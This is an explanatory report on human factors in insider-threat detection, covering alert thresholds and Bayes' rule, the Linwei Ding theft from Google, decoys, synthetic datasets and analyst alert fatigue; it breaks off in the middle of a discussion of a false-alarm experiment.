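# Human limits in AI-assisted insider-threat detection: alert fatigue, silence about colleagues, and how to design reporting

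## What insider-threat teams do and where they depend on people

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's information, systems or premises, such as an employee or contractor. Insider threat is the risk that an insider uses that access to do harm, deliberately or not. Government agencies and many companies have insider-threat teams, which collect and investigate warnings about insiders and advise on action. Some warnings are alerts, which software sends when someone's activity matches a rule or looks unusual. Others are reports, which are concerns that people raise. Some authors now also count AI systems as insiders, but here the term refers only to people.

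The harms have little in common except the access that makes them possible. A thief takes information or goods for personal gain or for someone else's. A leaker passes information to the press, the public or anyone else with no right to it, sometimes out of conviction. A saboteur damages systems or work. Some insiders attack or threaten the people around them, and many more do harm by honest mistake, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong address. Each harm leaves different traces. A record of downloads may expose a thief, but it is nearly useless for detecting someone who frightens colleagues, and in that case the people who work nearby have the best information.

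Counterintelligence is work to detect and stop spying by foreign states or rivals, including their recruitment of insiders. In the United States, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center coordinates this work across government. Defense One (2025) described how the center builds a picture of whole campaigns, such as Chinese efforts to recruit scientists and technical workers. An insider-threat team usually starts instead with one person's conduct, and may have to act before anyone knows who would benefit from it.

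### Who runs these programmes

The most formal rules apply to US government agencies. In October 2011 the president issued Executive Order 13587, on the security of classified networks and the sharing of classified information. The order set up the National Insider Threat Task Force, which the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence lead jointly, to develop a government-wide programme for deterring, detecting and mitigating insider threats. Minimum standards issued in 2012 require each agency to name a responsible senior official, bring together and analyse information from different offices, monitor activity on classified networks and train employees.

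The order and the standards still appear to be in force, though they may have been amended. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's website lists both as the task force's core documents, and the task force lists training for 2026. The centre's capacity to support the rules may be shrinking, since Defense One reported in September 2025 that a reorganisation had reduced its leadership.

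Private firms outside classified work have more freedom, and mostly receive advice rather than requirements. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US body that helps protect critical infrastructure, updated its insider-threat mitigation guide in September 2026, six years after the first edition. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, the new version covers remote work, the use of AI to deceive people inside an organisation, and employees who leave on bad terms. Nuclear sites have monitored people as well as systems for longer. US nuclear power plants must train staff to notice and report troubling behaviour in colleagues who have unescorted access.

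AI companies are a recent addition to the organisations concerned with insider threats. Their most valuable property includes model weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND, catalogues 38 ways an attacker might get at weights. It recommends, among other measures, setting up an insider-threat programme and reducing the number of people with access.

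### The path of a concern

An engineer who copies several dozen files to a personal account over a weekend might come to an insider-threat team's attention in three ways. Software might flag the copying, but someone must first decide that it should watch for this and how many files are too many. The concern might also start with HR records, if they include a resignation letter that changes how the team interprets the copying. Or a colleague might report it, but she has to notice something, judge that it matters and then speak up, and she may stay silent even if she thinks it matters.

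The next step is triage, the first look at an alert or report. An analyst decides whether to close it or pursue it, with little context and with other alerts waiting. If the analyst pursues it, an investigator opens an inquiry and may check older logs, ask the engineer's manager whether the copying had a work purpose, and interview the engineer. The manager has to be candid, and the investigator has to judge whether the engineer's account is true. *CISA Issues New Guidance to Address Insider Threats* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agency recommends a multidisciplinary team and a hub that gathers, reviews and analyses information in one place. A hub can help because security may know about the files, HR about the resignation and the manager about a quarrel, and none of the three looks alarming alone.

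The insider-threat team advises, but managers, HR and lawyers usually make the decision, and they must weigh the evidence, fairness to the employee and what the law allows. They may restrict access, start disciplinary proceedings or call the police. They may also offer help. ExecutiveGov's summary of the CISA guide includes working directly with people who seem to be moving towards harm, to intervene before an incident. Or they may decide to close the case, after which nobody has much reason to look at it again.

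### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the systems that let large numbers of chips train AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for about a year. During that time he discussed a senior post with one Chinese start-up and founded another. The files concerned chips and the software that runs them, and the charges did not involve model weights.

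Google had controls that should have helped. It logged file transfers and compared where employees badged into buildings with where their computers connected from. The indictment describes these measures favourably, which prosecutors had a reason to do because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. But The Wire China, in its account of the trial, reported about 3 trillion data points a day in one Google logging system and six million events a day in the software that tracks uploads and downloads. A rule that flagged one upload or download in ten thousand would still give analysts 600 alerts a day.

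On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded another batch of files, 66 by The Wire China's count, and this time Google noticed. Some contained information about Google employees, so security staff suspected that he was looking for a new job and might try to take colleagues with him. Six days later a senior investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned Ding, who was in China, by video. Ding said that he had kept the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed an affidavit saying that he had deleted all copies, and Fuller closed the case.

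By that date Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages. Google's logs had already recorded those uploads, since staff found them when they searched his history three weeks later. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who follows such cases, told The Wire China that Google's insider-threat work had been "horrific". That seems too easy to say with hindsight. Fuller suspected poaching, got an answer that more or less addressed that suspicion, and didn't know about a company in Beijing. It is harder to defend ending the inquiry on Ding's own word when a search of older records could have tested it.

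A colleague also had relevant information. Ding had given his badge to his intern and asked her to swipe it now and then so that he would appear to be in the office. She testified that he had not told her he was going to China to raise money. She also said that employees often swiped badges for one another after Google introduced its return-to-office policy in 2023. If so, she may have considered it a small favour, although an investigator would have seen it as a warning. Google also did not catch the mismatch between a badge in California and a laptop in China, which is the comparison that the indictment describes.

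An outside tip reopened the case. Around 29 December, a still-unidentified person told Google that Ding had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing five weeks earlier. Google security suspended his access about an hour later, then searched his history and reviewed camera footage from the building's entrance. Google referred the matter to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

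In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. According to his ruling, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had stressed his application to a Shanghai talent programme, but he applied only in late 2023, after that period.

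On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to twelve months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported on 20 October, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. For now, he stands convicted of stealing trade secrets but not of espionage. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the secrets to anyone or opened the notes after uploading them. The distinction between theft and espionage would have changed little for Google's security staff in December 2023, because the files had left the company either way.

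### Four measures

Anyone who flags people, whether with software or by judgement, produces four possible outcomes.

| | Harmful insider | Innocent person |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Caught case | False alarm |
| Not flagged | Missed case | Rightly left alone |

The base rate is the share of people who are harmful insiders, or the share of days of activity that involve harmful acts. It is a property of the workforce, so no detector can change it. The rate per day is far lower than the rate per person, because even a thief spends most days doing ordinary work.

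Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a detector or reviewer flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that are flagged. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and it is the measure that most affects an analyst's daily work. People often confuse the last two. A false-positive rate of 1% means that 1 in 100 innocent cases is flagged, not that 99 in 100 alerts are right. When harmful insiders are very rare, precision can be very low even with a low false-positive rate.

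The same table applies to each stage of the path as well as to the whole, and the results can differ between stages. In early December 2023, Google's monitoring caught Ding but its inquiry missed him. Missed cases also add up across stages. If software flags 80% of real cases, analysts pursue 80% of those, and investigators confirm 80% of the ones pursued, the programme finds only 51% of real cases.

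### Failures that nobody can count

A programme can fail in several ways, and fixing one problem may worsen another. It can miss a case. It can find a case late, as Google did, about nineteen months after the first upload. It can cast suspicion on innocent staff, which hurts them and may teach their colleagues to keep quiet. The Wire China gives an example from law enforcement, the US government's China Initiative, whose prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin mostly failed and drew criticism from rights groups before the government ended it in 2022. A programme can also waste skilled people's time on false alerts. Lowering the alert threshold should reduce missed cases, but it also puts more innocent people under review and gives analysts more alerts to close.

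These failures are hard to weigh against each other because missed cases are hard to count. Managers can count alerts, closed cases and hours, but they learn of a missed case only when something else exposes it, such as the outside tip in Ding's case. An estimate of sensitivity based on known cases is therefore likely to be too high, because it leaves out undiscovered thefts. A year with no detected cases is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that nobody stole anything, that the monitoring deterred theft, or that the team missed it.

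Even recorded cases may be mislabelled. Ding's case would have looked like a modest success to an auditor reviewing Google's records on 9 December 2023, with an upload detected, an employee interviewed within a week, a signed affidavit and a closed file, but three weeks later the same file was evidence of a missed case. Organisations can estimate some of what they miss, for instance by planting realistic fake cases, but those estimates depend on how closely the fakes resemble real insiders.

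## Deciding which alerts reach a person

Monitoring software can score almost everything an employee does on a work computer, so an organisation has to decide which scores deserve an analyst's time. Usually it sets a threshold, and the software alerts someone when a score is above it and otherwise only keeps a record. A short calculation, which often gives a surprising result, is a better way to set the threshold than choosing it by feel and adjusting it after complaints.

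### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a firm has 20,000 staff, four of whom are harmful insiders. Once a year, it runs a detector over everyone's records to look for unusual copying of files. The detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so on average it flags 3.6 of the four insiders and about 200 of the other 19,996 people. Only 3.6 of roughly 204 alerts are real, so the precision is a little under 2%.

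Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer and works for any set of figures. With I for "this person is a harmful insider" and A for "the software raised an alert":

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

The left side is the precision. On the right, P(I) is the base rate, P(A | I) is the sensitivity and P(A | not I) is the false-positive rate. For the firm, the precision is 0.0002 × 0.9 ÷ (0.0002 × 0.9 + 0.9998 × 0.01), or 0.018.

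*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the rule to software that looks for break-ins to computer systems. Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines wrote a million audit records a day. There were two intrusions a day, and each touched ten records. If ten records count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the site would get about 100 false alarms a day, and precision would fall to about 2%. Axelsson compared these requirements with published test results and found that the anomaly detectors tested had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. The same calculation applies to current detectors, though the products in those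 tests are long gone.

His main conclusion was that false alarms limit a detector far more than missed intrusions do. The same is true of the firm's detector. Catching all four insiders instead of 3.6 would raise its precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 3.5%.

The number of insiders is the least certain input, since nobody can count the ones who escape notice. But even with forty insiders instead of four, precision would be about 15%, so roughly five in six alerts would still flag innocent people.

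### An alert budget

Insider-threat tools mostly score activity as it happens, which produces far more false alerts than a yearly check. If the firm's detector scores everyone each day with the same 1% false-alert rate, it will produce about 200 false alerts a day, or 50,000 over a year of 250 working days. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 100 analyst-hours a day, the full-time work of about thirteen people. If the errors were random, 92% of innocent staff would also be reviewed at least once in the year. In practice, the errors probably affect the same people repeatedly, such as system administrators, whose normal work looks unusual.

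A team can instead start with the number of alerts it can review properly and work backwards. Ten false alerts a day take five hours, about what one careful analyst can manage alongside other duties. Ten alerts among 20,000 people is a false-positive rate of 0.05% per person per day, one-twentieth of the detector's current rate. The team raises the threshold until the daily volume falls to ten and accepts the sensitivity that results. It can measure the volume within a week or two on its own live data, because nearly every alert is false, but sensitivity is much harder to measure.

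Google has built a detector around a budget of this kind, ten audits a day in a company with more than 100,000 employees. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which has run there since 2018. The paper reports a false-positive rate below 0.01% per user per day, which works out at about ten people a day for a workforce of that size.

Facade scores each access by how poorly it fits the employee, regardless of how much the employee does. One neural network turns facts about the employee, such as role, team, projects and meetings, into a list of numbers. Another does the same for a document or database, based on who has used it before. Google's engineers train the networks on ordinary work, so that an employee and a file that belong together get similar numbers. They use mismatched pairs as stand-ins for suspicious accesses, so they need no examples of past thefts.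 An access gets a high score when the two lists are far apart.

Facade reduces the number of alerts in two more ways. It drops an odd event if several people with similar colleagues do much the same thing at about the same time, because they probably share a business reason. It also groups each person's odd events, so that an analyst reviews the person once with all the evidence.

The evidence for Facade is better than for most detectors, although it comes from the people who built it. They tested it by mixing simulated attacks into Google's own activity, so at least the innocent behaviour was real. They also say it exposed several unsuspected malicious events in its first weeks. They don't claim that it catches everyone, and they describe lower sensitivity as a necessary trade-off. Facade was running throughout the year in which Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files, and its design suggests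 why it may not have helped. If Ding mostly took documents that his job required him to open, his accesses would have looked normal for him.

Commercial tools let customers set the threshold. In its guidance for Purview Insider Risk Management, Microsoft sensibly advises customers with too many alerts to adjust their thresholds, refine which people a policy covers and review high-severity alerts first. It also suggests dismissing alerts in bulk, up to 400 at a time, which seems a poor habit. A team that dismisses 400 alerts unread has in effect raised its threshold without choosing the new level or knowing what it discarded. For customers with too few alerts, Microsoft recommends switching on more indicators. But a firm with four insiders should expect quiet weeks, so a team needs other evidence that it is missing cases before it follows that advice.

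A limit on daily alerts makes the workload manageable, but almost all of the alerts are still false. Ten false alerts a day add up to 2,500 a year, against at most four insiders. If there are four and each sets off one alert, the analyst sees about 625 false alerts for every real one, and people in those conditions tend to stop looking closely.

### Results from simulated companies

Many published detectors have much better figures than these, but most were tested on simulated data. Employers rarely let outsiders study their staff's logs, and there are few confirmed insiders, so researchers rely on Carnegie Mellon University's CERT insider-threat dataset, which simulates a company's logins, emails, web visits, file use and removable drive use.

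In *Bridging the Gap* (2013), Glasser and Lindauer explained how they generated data of this kind for a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their simulated employees have jobs, friends, interests, personalities and a level of job satisfaction that affects their punctuality, among other things. Glasser and Lindauer worked with counterintelligence experts to devise a few incidents, which they inserted into the simulated company. In one, an employee whose group has suffered layoffs grows angry and uploads documents for personal gain.

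The dataset has far too many insiders to represent a workplace. *Insight-LLM* (2025), which tests a detector built on a language model, counts 70 malicious employees among the 1,000 in release r4.2. That is 7%, or 350 times the share in the firm of 20,000. If the firm ran its detector on r4.2, with sensitivity and false-positive rate unchanged, it would get 63 true alerts and about 9 false ones, and precision would rise from 2% to 87%. Researchers often report an F1 score, an average of precision and sensitivity that is low if either is low. This detector would score 0.89 on r4.2 and 0.03 in the firm.

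Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector labels correctly, is even less informative, because a program that never flagged anybody in the firm of 20,000 would be 99.98% accurate. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) presents a detector that reached 96.61% accuracy on several CERT releases combined.

Newer synthetic data can have the same problem. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman and Hastings (2025) had a language model write system logs in which 1% of the messages pointed to an insider threat, and said this reflected real-world distributions. That 1% is fifty times the firm's share of insiders, and the firm's share of messages pointing to a threat would be even lower, because insiders spend most of their time on ordinary work.

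Unrealistic innocent behaviour in a dataset is harder to correct for than an unrealistic base rate, which can be corrected with Bayes' rule. Kantchelian and colleagues object that the CERT dataset draws its normal activity at random from fixed probabilities, which makes it much more predictable than real work, so a detector that raises few false alerts there may raise many in a real company. *Chimera* (2025) makes a similar criticism and offers a rival dataset in which AI agents play the employees. Flynt (2026) reports in *OrgForge-IT* that existing detectors average an F1 of 0.99 on CERT data and 0.83 on Chimera's. The drop from a simulation to a live workplace could well be larger than this drop between two simulations.

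Glasser and Lindauer warned about this themselves. Researchers can use their data to check, for instance, whether a program correctly picks out the 0.1% of staff who use USB drives most, but not whether those people are more likely to be malicious, because the data's makers decided how malicious people behave. A good score therefore shows only that the detector finds the kind of insider the data's makers imagined.

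*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) calls CERT "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset", although the data are simulated. It also treats its results on CERT r4.2 as a test of how well its method carries over to the outside world. By combining evidence from behaviour, email and sequences of events, the method cut false positives from the baseline's 79.72 a day to 6.32 among r4.2's 1,000 employees. The same rate among 20,000 people would produce 126 false alerts a day, more than twelve times the firm's alert budget, even if real staff were as predictable as simulated ones.

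A buyer who compares products by their headline scores can easily choose the wrong one. Flynt tested ten language models on a simulated company and found that models with identical F1 scores for their final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how often they raised false alarms about ordinary activity. A buyer would learn more by running each product on their own logs for a month before signing and counting the alerts per thousand staff per day.

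### MITRE's experiment with real employees

In 2021 MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, ran an experiment on a live corporate network. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes how 150 employees had to search for sensitive internal information, collect it and send it out. One group got a scenario in which this was part of their everyday job for a government customer. A second group got a nearly identical scenario in which the information was going to a competitor. A third group, who had deep expertise in cyber attack and defence, also got the competitor scenario. Sensors recorded everyone's computer activity during the week of the task and the weeks before and after, and the researchers questioned participants about their decisions.

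The design is clever because everyone handled sensitive files and sent them out, so a detector could not separate the groups by that behaviour alone. The groups still differed in how they searched for and collected information. MITRE gives the detailed indicators only to people who run insider-risk programmes, which is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check how strong the indicators are.

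MITRE later analysed whether the order of activities mattered (*Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat*, 2024). The team generated nearly six million sequences from 8,000 recorded activities and found 13 that might help identify malicious participants. With so many candidates, chance alone could account for those 13. MITRE advises programmes to look for risky activities that occur together, in any order. It also advises against treating out-of-hours work as a sign of risk unless it is extreme, which should spare parents and people who work across time zones some needless suspicion.

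MITRE also judged that anomaly detection was not helpful, which is hard to reconcile with Google's experience, but the two may have tested different things. MITRE gave innocent and malicious participants the same unusual task, so both groups probably departed from their normal habits to a similar degree. Google's engineers simulated attackers who sought material that did not fit their role. An anomaly detector may be able to find people who stray from their usual work without being able to tell why they did. If so, it would be of little use against someone who steals files from his own project.

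The experiment has serious limits. The participants acted with permission, so nobody risked prison or had spent months deciding whether to act. All 150 worked remotely because of the pandemic, although MITRE compared them with 150 on-site employees from a 2018 study and found that most indicators held for both groups. More important for setting thresholds, we cannot tell from the experiment how many of 20,000 people doing ordinary jobs would show the same signs in a year. MITRE's *Malicious Insiders’ Information Search and Collection Indicators from UAM* describes the indicators as ready for evaluation in working programmes, so results from live use are still to come.

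### Combining signals

If no single detector is believable enough, a team can require two pieces of evidence before it interrupts anyone. The effect of each piece is easy to calculate with odds. With four insiders among 20,000 staff, the odds that a given person is an insider are 1 to 4,999. A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of insiders who show it divided by the share of innocent people who show it. Multiplying the odds by this ratio updates them. The copying detector flags 90% of insiders and 1% of others, so its ratio is 90. An alert therefore moves the odds to 90 to 4,999, or about 1 to 56, which is the same precision of just under 2% as before.

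Suppose the firm also searches company registers and finds an undeclared outside business for half of its harmful insiders and 1% of everyone else, a ratio of 50. If the two signals are independent, someone who shows both has odds of 4,500 to 4,999 of being a harmful insider, or a probability of about 47%. That is high enough to call the alert high-confidence.

As a result, the firm misses some cases. The copying detector alone finds 3.6 insiders on average, but only half of those, 1.8, also show up in the register search.

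Multiplying the ratios works only if the signals are independent, meaning that innocent people who show one are no more likely than other innocent people to show the other, and likewise for insiders. Signals from the same computer are often not independent. Suppose the firm replaces the register search with an alert for large volumes of outgoing data, which also has a ratio of 50 on its own. An engineer who is moving to a new laptop will copy many files and also send a lot of data. If a quarter of the 200 innocent people flagged for copying also trigger the outgoing-data alert, 50 remain flagged instead of 2. The real precision is then 3.5%, but a team that multiplied the two ratios would believe it was 47%.

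A team can check for this in its own records by taking everyone the copying detector flagged last year, nearly all of them innocent, and counting how many also set off the other alert. If that share is far above the other alert's usual rate, the two alerts are partly measuring the same thing. Estimating how often real insiders set off both is harder because the firm has so few to study, so for that half of the ratio the team must use results from experiments such as MITRE's or guess.

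Independent evidence is more likely to come from outside the computer logs, such as from building records or a colleague's report. Even then, the team has to consider whether the signals share a cause. For example, an employee's resignation appears in the HR system and also makes the employee more likely to copy personal files before leaving.

### Decoys

A decoy is a file, account or message planted so that almost nobody has an innocent reason to touch it. The idea is fairly old. *A Survey of Methods for Detecting Intentional Insider Threats Against Digital Systems* (Bridgeman, 2021) cites work from 2003 that placed decoy systems on internal networks to see whether insiders would attack them. Glasser and Lindauer also put decoy files into their simulated company.

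Decoys are useful because people who aren't insiders rarely touch them, which makes the denominator of the likelihood ratio small. Suppose that over a year half of the firm's insiders touch a decoy, and 1 in 100,000 of everyone else does. The likelihood ratio is then 50,000. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4,999 by this ratio gives odds of about 10 to 1, or a 91% probability that someone who touches a decoy is an insider, without any other evidence. Here are the alerts side by side, with averages for one year.

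| Alert raised for | Insiders caught, of 4 | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual copying | 3.6 | 200 | 1.8% |
| Copying and undeclared business (independent) | 1.8 | 2 | 47% |
| Copying and outgoing data (correlated) | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Touching a decoy | 2 | 0.2 | 91% |

All these rates are assumptions, and the decoy's are the most easily upset. A backup program or search tool that opens files under an employee's name, or a file name that tempts the curious, can raise the rate at which innocent people trigger the decoy. If that rate is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, precision falls from 91% to 9%. Even if none of the 20,000 staff touches the decoy by accident in a year, the true yearly rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 20,000, by the usual rule of thumb for events not yet observed. At that rate, precision would be only 40%. That is still very good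 for an insider alert, but a team shouldn't tell its managers that a touched decoy proves guilt.

The period a rate covers also matters. If 1 in 100,000 were the chance per day, the firm would see about 50 innocent touches a year, and precision would be under 4%. The period matters just as much when a team combines signals. Two independent alerts that each flag 1% of innocent people per day will coincide for two innocent people every day, or 500 a year. A rule that combines any two alerts from the same year would catch most of the workforce. MITRE says more research is needed on how close together activities should be before a team combines them. Until then, a team can try several windows on its own data and count how many people each one flags.

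### The Rippling and Deel dispute

A lawsuit between two HR and payroll software companies has made one alleged decoy fairly well known. Rippling sued Deel in March 2025, accusing it of paying Keith O'Brien, a Rippling employee in Ireland, to pass on confidential information. Deel denies this. According to Blasting News' *Rippling contro Deel* (2026), Rippling created a sham Slack channel called "d-defectors" and sent a legal letter to Deel's leadership. The court papers allege that O'Brien looked for the channel straight away.

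If the letter was the only place where people outside Rippling could have learned of the channel, the logic is strong. An employee with no link to Deel's leadership would have had no reason to search for that name on that day. The prior odds were presumably also much better than 1 to 4,999, since a company doesn't usually prepare a trap like this unless it already suspects a leak. Rippling's alleged decoy tested one specific suspicion, whereas a decoy file sits in a folder for years to detect anyone who opens it.

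Even on Rippling's account, a search shows only that the name reached O'Brien and that he acted on it, not why. Deel alleges in its counterclaims that O'Brien was a whistleblower who had raised concerns about Rippling's business, and that Rippling pressured him to tell a false story. Rippling denies that. Blasting News reports a sworn statement by O'Brien, filed in an Irish court, that describes monthly payments and encrypted messages.

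No court has yet decided whose account is true. On 25 September, Judge Charles Breyer refused to block O'Brien's testimony and sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration (Stan, 2026, *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case*). He also declined to revisit his February decision to let Rippling's racketeering and trade-secret claims proceed. The US Justice Department has reportedly opened a criminal investigation into Deel (National Law Review, *Compliance Considerations from Reported DOJ Corporate Espionage Probe*). Deel said it was not aware of one and would cooperate with the authorities. Deel has also sued Rippling in Delaware and accuses Rippling of spying on it.

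### Slow and careful insiders

One objection to high thresholds is that they let the most dangerous people through. Someone who copies a few files a week never looks unusual on any one day. Bridgeman points out that a sophisticated insider who knows how the detection works can adjust to it, and such a person will not open a file that looks like bait. The decoy that half of insiders touch may therefore catch mainly careless ones.

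The objection is partly correct, because in the firm of 20,000, the rule that requires both copying and an undeclared business misses more than half of the insiders. A team can catch some of those it misses by running several high-confidence alerts and acting when any one of them fires. If the decoy and the combined rule work independently, together they catch an average of 2.9 of the four insiders, with about two false alerts a year. But an insider who is careful to avoid one is probably careful to avoid the other, so 2.9 is likely too high.

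A rule that requires two signals also misses some types of case entirely. Flynt's simulated company includes a negligent employee called Jordan, who leaves passwords and similar secrets in notes attached to code. That mistake appears in only one kind of record, so the rule could never flag Jordan, however often it happened. Flynt concludes that each type of threat needs its own threshold. Honest mistakes may not need an analyst at all, because software could send Jordan a request to remove the password.

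A better way to catch slow theft is to keep weak signals without letting them interrupt anyone. The software records each signal under the person's name, and nobody reviews them until a high-confidence alert or a colleague's report gives a reason to. On its own, a weak signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves the odds from 1:4,999 to about 1:1,666, which is too low to justify opening a case. But if an alert has already put the probability at 47%, the same signal raises it to 73%, provided the two are independent.

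If Google's December 2023 alert about Ding had opened with a list of his earlier uploads, the investigator might well have found Ding's explanation harder to accept.

A long history can also make an innocent person look guilty. If a weak signal fires for 1% of innocent employees each day, more than nine in ten of them will have at least one on file after a year, and an analyst who already suspects somebody can easily read a pattern into these records. The display should therefore show how common such a history is among people in similar jobs. People may also be tempted to browse a store of everyone's minor oddities, so the firm needs to limit who can open it and how long it keeps the records.

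Running totals can catch some slow thefts without any other trigger. A few files a week add up to hundreds in a year, and the total may stand out against what colleagues in the same job copy. Microsoft's product includes a detector for cumulative copying. A team should treat the total as a new signal, with its own measured false-positive rate and its own share of the alert budget. It shouldn't assess the total by multiplying the ratios for each day, because the days are strongly correlated, since someone whose job involves moving files will move them every week.

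Alerts will still miss an insider who takes little, opens nothing unusual and touches no decoy. A threshold low enough to flag that person would also flag thousands of others, and an analyst would have no reason to single out the real case. The organisation then depends on somebody noticing and speaking up.

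## Reviewing alerts without losing attention

Alert fatigue is the loss of care and trust that comes from reviewing many alerts that are nearly all false. The term covers at least four problems. Analysts may have more alerts than they have time to review, their attention may fade during a shift, they may overlook real cases because those are so rare, or they may have learned to distrust the software. These problems often occur together, but solving one can leave the others unsolved. A limit on daily alerts, for instance, addresses only overload.

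Most of the evidence comes from network-security analysts, who work in security operations centres and look for attacks on an organisation's computers. Some comes from laboratory volunteers, radiologists and baggage screeners. Very little comes from insider-threat teams, so applying the evidence to their work takes some judgement.

### Four ways to miss a real alert

Analysts can receive more alerts than they have time to examine. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of staff at security operations centres, in which those who received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked in centres with fewer than 20 analysts. If 20 people shared 100,000 alerts, each would have under six seconds per alert in an eight-hour day. That is too little time, so analysts find ways to avoid examining every alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation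 in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them: using rules to suppress whole groups of alerts, skimming by severity, and relying too much on the software's own severity scores.

The study of fading attention began in 1943, when the British air force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for rare irregular movements in sessions of more than two hours. They noticed fewer as time went on, and even highly motivated people made mistakes, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*. The review *The vigilance decrement* describes a later experiment in which responses slowed over 40 to 50 minutes of watching and improved after an interruption at 40 minutes.

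An alert stays on the screen until somebody closes it, whereas the signals in Mackworth's experiments disappeared in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes this distinction for radiologists, whose images also stay on the screen. A brief lapse in attention does little harm in this kind of review, and the greater danger is that reviewers look at an alert or image and still miss what it shows.

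People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage-screening task, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that cutting the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled volunteers' miss rate, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports. The usual explanation, set out in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and so miss more. Training doesn't remove the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and US airport screeners. In North American breast screening, about three or four women in 1,000 have cancer. In the firm of 20,000, even with a limit of ten alerts a day, only about one alert in 626 is real. That is roughly half the cancer rate, so the firm's analyst has a harder search than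 a radiologist in this respect.

Learned distrust, or the cry-wolf effect, is different because the analyst judges the alert before looking at it. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) reviews experiments in which Bliss and others told people that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. People obeyed the alarm at about the stated rate. If a quarter of alarms are real and someone obeys a random quarter of them, they miss about three-quarters of the real ones. When people had no means of checking an alarm, they tended to obey all of them or ignore all of them.

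Outsiders often struggle to tell which of these problems caused a missed threat. Before the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target, new detection software flagged the malware. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been sceptical of the software. That is plausible, but an overloaded team could also have failed to act.

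### An experiment with 50% and 86% false alarms

Layman and Roden tested how the share of false alarms affects the person reviewing alerts. In 2019 they recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing mailing lists, the IT security office and two security courses. Each volunteer played a junior analyst and judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. The screen showed details such as the cities, the time gap and the number of failed logins. A playbook gave typical travel times and a level of concern for each city. The volunteer chose whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst.

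One group of volunteers saw 25 real alarms and 25 false ones, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false. Nobody told either group how reliable the software was or whether their answers were right. Layman and Roden excluded one person who failed an attention check, which left 25 people in the first group and 26 in the second.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, median | 83% | 86% |
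| Sensitivity, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Precision of escalations, median | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Alarms judged correctly, mean | 75% | 76% |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in sensitivity was not. Layman and Roden conclude that a lower false-alarm rate would make analysts considerably more accurate. One volunteer in the 86% group said they escalated extra alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

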